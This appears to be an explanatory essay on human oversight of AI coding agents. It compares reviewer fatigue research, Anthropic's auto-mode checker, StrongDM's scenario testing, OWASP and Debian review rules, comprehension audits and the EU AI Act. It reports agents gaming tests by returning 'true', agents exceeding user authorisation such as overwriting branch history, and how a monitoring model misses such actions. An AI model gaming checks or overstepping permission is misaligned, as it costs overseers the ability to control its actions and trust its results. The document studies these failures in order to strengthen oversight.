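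*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recounts the most relevant evidence on skill, which comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. Both studies looked at people doing a task with AI's help, not at experienced reviewers supervising agents for months. The claim that supervision itself erodes skill is therefore still an extrapolation, though it fits what Bainbridge reported about plant operators.

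Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies. In the billing job, the developer might write down how precise the new price column must be before seeing the agent's version, so the agent's choice doesn't influence theirs. Before copying the customer records, the agent might ask what assumption the developer's approval rests on. The developer's employer would schedule breaks, have developers do some work without AI, and make sure whoever approves a change doesn't benefit from approving it.

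Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Measuring the detection rate well takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 54%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers stay attentive. But reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of real mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

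Another of their warning signs is review time that doesn't rise as the agent's work gets more complex. This sign is harder to interpret because, in the review-time model, even a perfectly alert reviewer spends less time once the work becomes too hard to judge.

One objection is that these remedies slow people down, when they use agents to save time. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, but reply that users' preferences are a poor guide to good oversight. They add that developers who train agents on tired reviewers' approvals will get agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. A second objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while a long plan unfolds.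 That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. The researchers have also tested few of their remedies on people who supervise agents.

### Being able to intervene

Anthropic thinks people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. It advises lawmakers not to require approval of each action, because it expects this to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends that developers instead give users a reliable view of what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it, and train models to ask when they are unsure. Its main evidence is that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, and that its automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

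In the check that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, the agent can read files without review by a second model. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. A second Claude model checks most other actions against more than 20 rules, such as a ban on mass deletion of stored data. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it reasons at more length before deciding. When it blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and hands over to the user.

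The check looks for dangerous actions, not for mistakes in general. In the billing job, the agent would define the price column by editing a file inside the project, so the second model would never examine that step. The second model would probably also allow the script that copies the records, since the user asked for it. So someone would still have to review the result.

Mitchell and colleagues object that a person who hasn't followed the work may also not know when to step in, or what to do when the agent hands over. A user who takes over after three blocked actions in a row is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator called in by an alarm. Anthropic's best reply is that users do step in, and more often with experience, but they can't respond to a defect that shows no sign of itself.

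Anthropic doesn't claim that the approach works everywhere. It advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. It also notes that software is unusually easy to test and compare before release, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Nearly half the agent activity it studied was software engineering, so its evidence comes largely from a field where work is easier to check.

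### No human reviewer, or always one

One team at the software company StrongDM has gone further, and its rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". According to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the team began with ordinary tests instead of review, but the agent took shortcuts, such as writing code that just returned "true". So the team wrote scenarios describing what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase, where the agent couldn't rewrite them. A model estimates what share of the runs would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

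McCarthy gives no defect rates, so the main evidence that this works is that a company builds software this way. OpenAI has also built software with little or no human involvement, according to Newman and colleagues. Running scenarios in bulk should expose many failures that a tired reviewer would miss. But a million runs won't expose the rounding error if every scenario uses prices in whole cents.

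Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the rule inverts how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. At StrongDM, people still specify what the software should do and correct it at the level of the whole system. That answers part of the objection, since a company can be responsible for a product whose code nobody read, but it doesn't settle who within the company should have noticed a particular fault.

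OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes the opposite position. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* requires a human owner for every AI-generated change, and explicit approval from a developer who has reviewed and understood it. Approval by another AI doesn't count. Reviewers should check every file, because agents often change files unrelated to the request, and reviewers who focus on the request miss them. Defra, the British environment department, also requires human review, with a second reviewer for security-critical code.

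In August 2026, Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, rejected a proposed ban on AI-written contributions, which lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. Under the winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and stay responsible for it. Newman and colleagues describe both OWASP and Debian as requiring human review of all pull requests. Debian's resolution sets a lower standard, because the reviewer can be the same person who set the agent to work.

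The main objection to these rules is that they require approval but can't ensure that reviewers understood what they approved. Their defenders can point to a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But journal reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more errors than anonymous reviewers did. Accountability probably helps most when someone will find out what the reviewer missed, and a defect that causes no visible failure may never be discovered.

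### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing understanding directly at companies that develop the most advanced AI and increasingly use AI to do the research. Independent auditors would work inside such a company for months, learn its systems and choose pieces of work to examine. A piece might be an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains a model, even if hundreds of agents produced it.

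The auditors study the work before telling the people responsible about the audit, then call them to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. The people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results showed. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. For each important aspect, at least one of them must give an adequate answer and must have understood that aspect when the team approved the work. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field knows.

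| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could explain every aspect examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | Understanding was lacking in a less critical part | A deadline for putting it right |
| Failure | Nobody understood something important | The company pauses every release that depends on the work |

After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. Individuals would face no discipline, which would give them less reason to bluff.

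Auditors would examine only a sample. If teams would fail an audit on 25% of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Sampling suits the proposal's aim of detecting a general loss of understanding, but it does little to catch a particular mistake. At a company that completes 1,000 pieces of work every three months, 17 audits in that time cover less than 2%.

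The evidence that understanding is declining is indirect, because it measures code and comments rather than what anyone understood. In public AI projects on GitHub, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate where there were signs of AI use, and to 46% elsewhere. But if reviewers had written as many comments as before while the code grew by 183%, the rate would have fallen to 35%. So reviewers may be spreading the same effort over more code, rather than trying less.

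Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a leading AI company. Auditors might be lenient with a company that pays them, so the proposal favours outside auditors whom the company doesn't choose. The short notice is meant to stop contributors from cramming. A harder objection to answer is that someone can understand the work and still miss its errors. For example, a developer could explain every part of the billing job without knowing about four-decimal prices.

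Under the proposal, people should have to understand the work until someone makes a strong case that AI review is safe enough. This is also its response to a further objection, that people needn't understand the work if AI reviewers check it better. The response is most convincing for AI research, where a mistake may end up inside the next model and be hard to remove.

### Limiting what people delegate

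Others would keep some tasks away from agents. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, called for a rule that no AI system may copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Mitchell and others argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. Lifland and others have proposed limits on how much computing power companies can use for capabilities research, and a mandatory delay before they use a new model for AI research.

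The case for such limits is strongest where nobody can check the work and a mistake would be permanent, but it is hard to decide where to set them. In a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

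Restricting particular actions is easier. Anthropic designed its check never to approve sending a company's code or secrets outside the company. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company could likewise require human approval for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so a typical job of 200 steps would produce one or two requests for approval instead of a hundred. People might well read so few. The rounding error would still get through, because defining a column is easy to undo until the wrong bills go out.

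### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The duty in Article 14 falls mainly on how a system is built. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects the people overseeing such a system to be able to:

- watch for anomalies
- stay alert to automation bias and overreliance
- interpret the system's output
- intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system produces

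They must also be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, though *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that the Act doesn't specify how well. The article doesn't require approval of every step. It also wouldn't cover most coding agents, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, such as in hiring or credit scoring.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the obligations in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Article 14. Leaseurope, a trade association, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Raposo (2026),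 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments delayed the rules but changed little of substance. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors escape blame when the algorithms fail. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

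Much of the evidence on agents supports Green's first point. For example, Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but experiments have found that training and instructions don't prevent it. His second point doesn't always follow. Some oversight does work, such as when reviewers get the right facts or compare old and new bills, and abolishing the requirement could leave nobody checking. His demand for evidence is more useful. Before allowing a system's use, a regulator could ask what share of planted errors its overseers catch. The rule would then require oversight that works, rather than just the appointment of an overseer.

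### Whether attention can be trained

Mitchell and colleagues would train reviewers to notice when their attention is flagging and to read AI output sceptically. They would also conserve reviewers' attention by giving them breaks and fewer requests. Anthropic relies mainly on conserving attention. OWASP assumes in its rules that reviewers will be attentive whenever a change needs approval.

Instruction alone has a poor record. Training journal reviewers, for example, produced only small gains. Practice with feedback looks more promising, since both the people searching images for rare targets and the programmers looking for silent defects did better after it. If attention can be trained, planted errors with quick feedback seem more likely to work than a course on automation bias.

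Rationing approval prompts has limits too. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, and people in Yan's experiment who received fewer prompts judged them no better. Asking less often removes fatigue, but it doesn't give reviewers the facts they lack or a reason to care about the answer. A company that cuts prompts from a hundred to two should therefore use some of the time it saves to make those two easier to judge.

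### Whether the checker shares the agent's mistakes

The case for automated checks depends on how often the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. In auto mode, one Claude model judges another. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the checker so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also withholds the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. These precautions can't prevent mistakes that both models make because they learned from similar data.

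Anthropic tested an early version of the checker on 52 real actions in which agents had exceeded what users authorised, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, both the agent and the checker took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history, which the user hadn't necessarily given.

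A second checker would cut the share of such actions missed from 17% to about 3% if its errors were independent of the first's, but would not lower it if it misread the same instructions in the same way. Scenarios and tests have this weakness too. Keeping them outside the codebase stops an agent from rewriting them, but they will still pass wrong code if their author shares the agent's misunderstanding.

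In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other. Yet Anthropic's testers blocked very few of the dangerous commands that its checker let through, so making different errors helps little if nobody is paying attention. People may be most useful for answering questions about permission. Someone who hasn't followed the work can't easily judge command 140, but they know whether "clean up" was meant to include deleting anything, and can answer in seconds. The checker would have to ask in cases where it now assumes the answer, and Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the checker's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.
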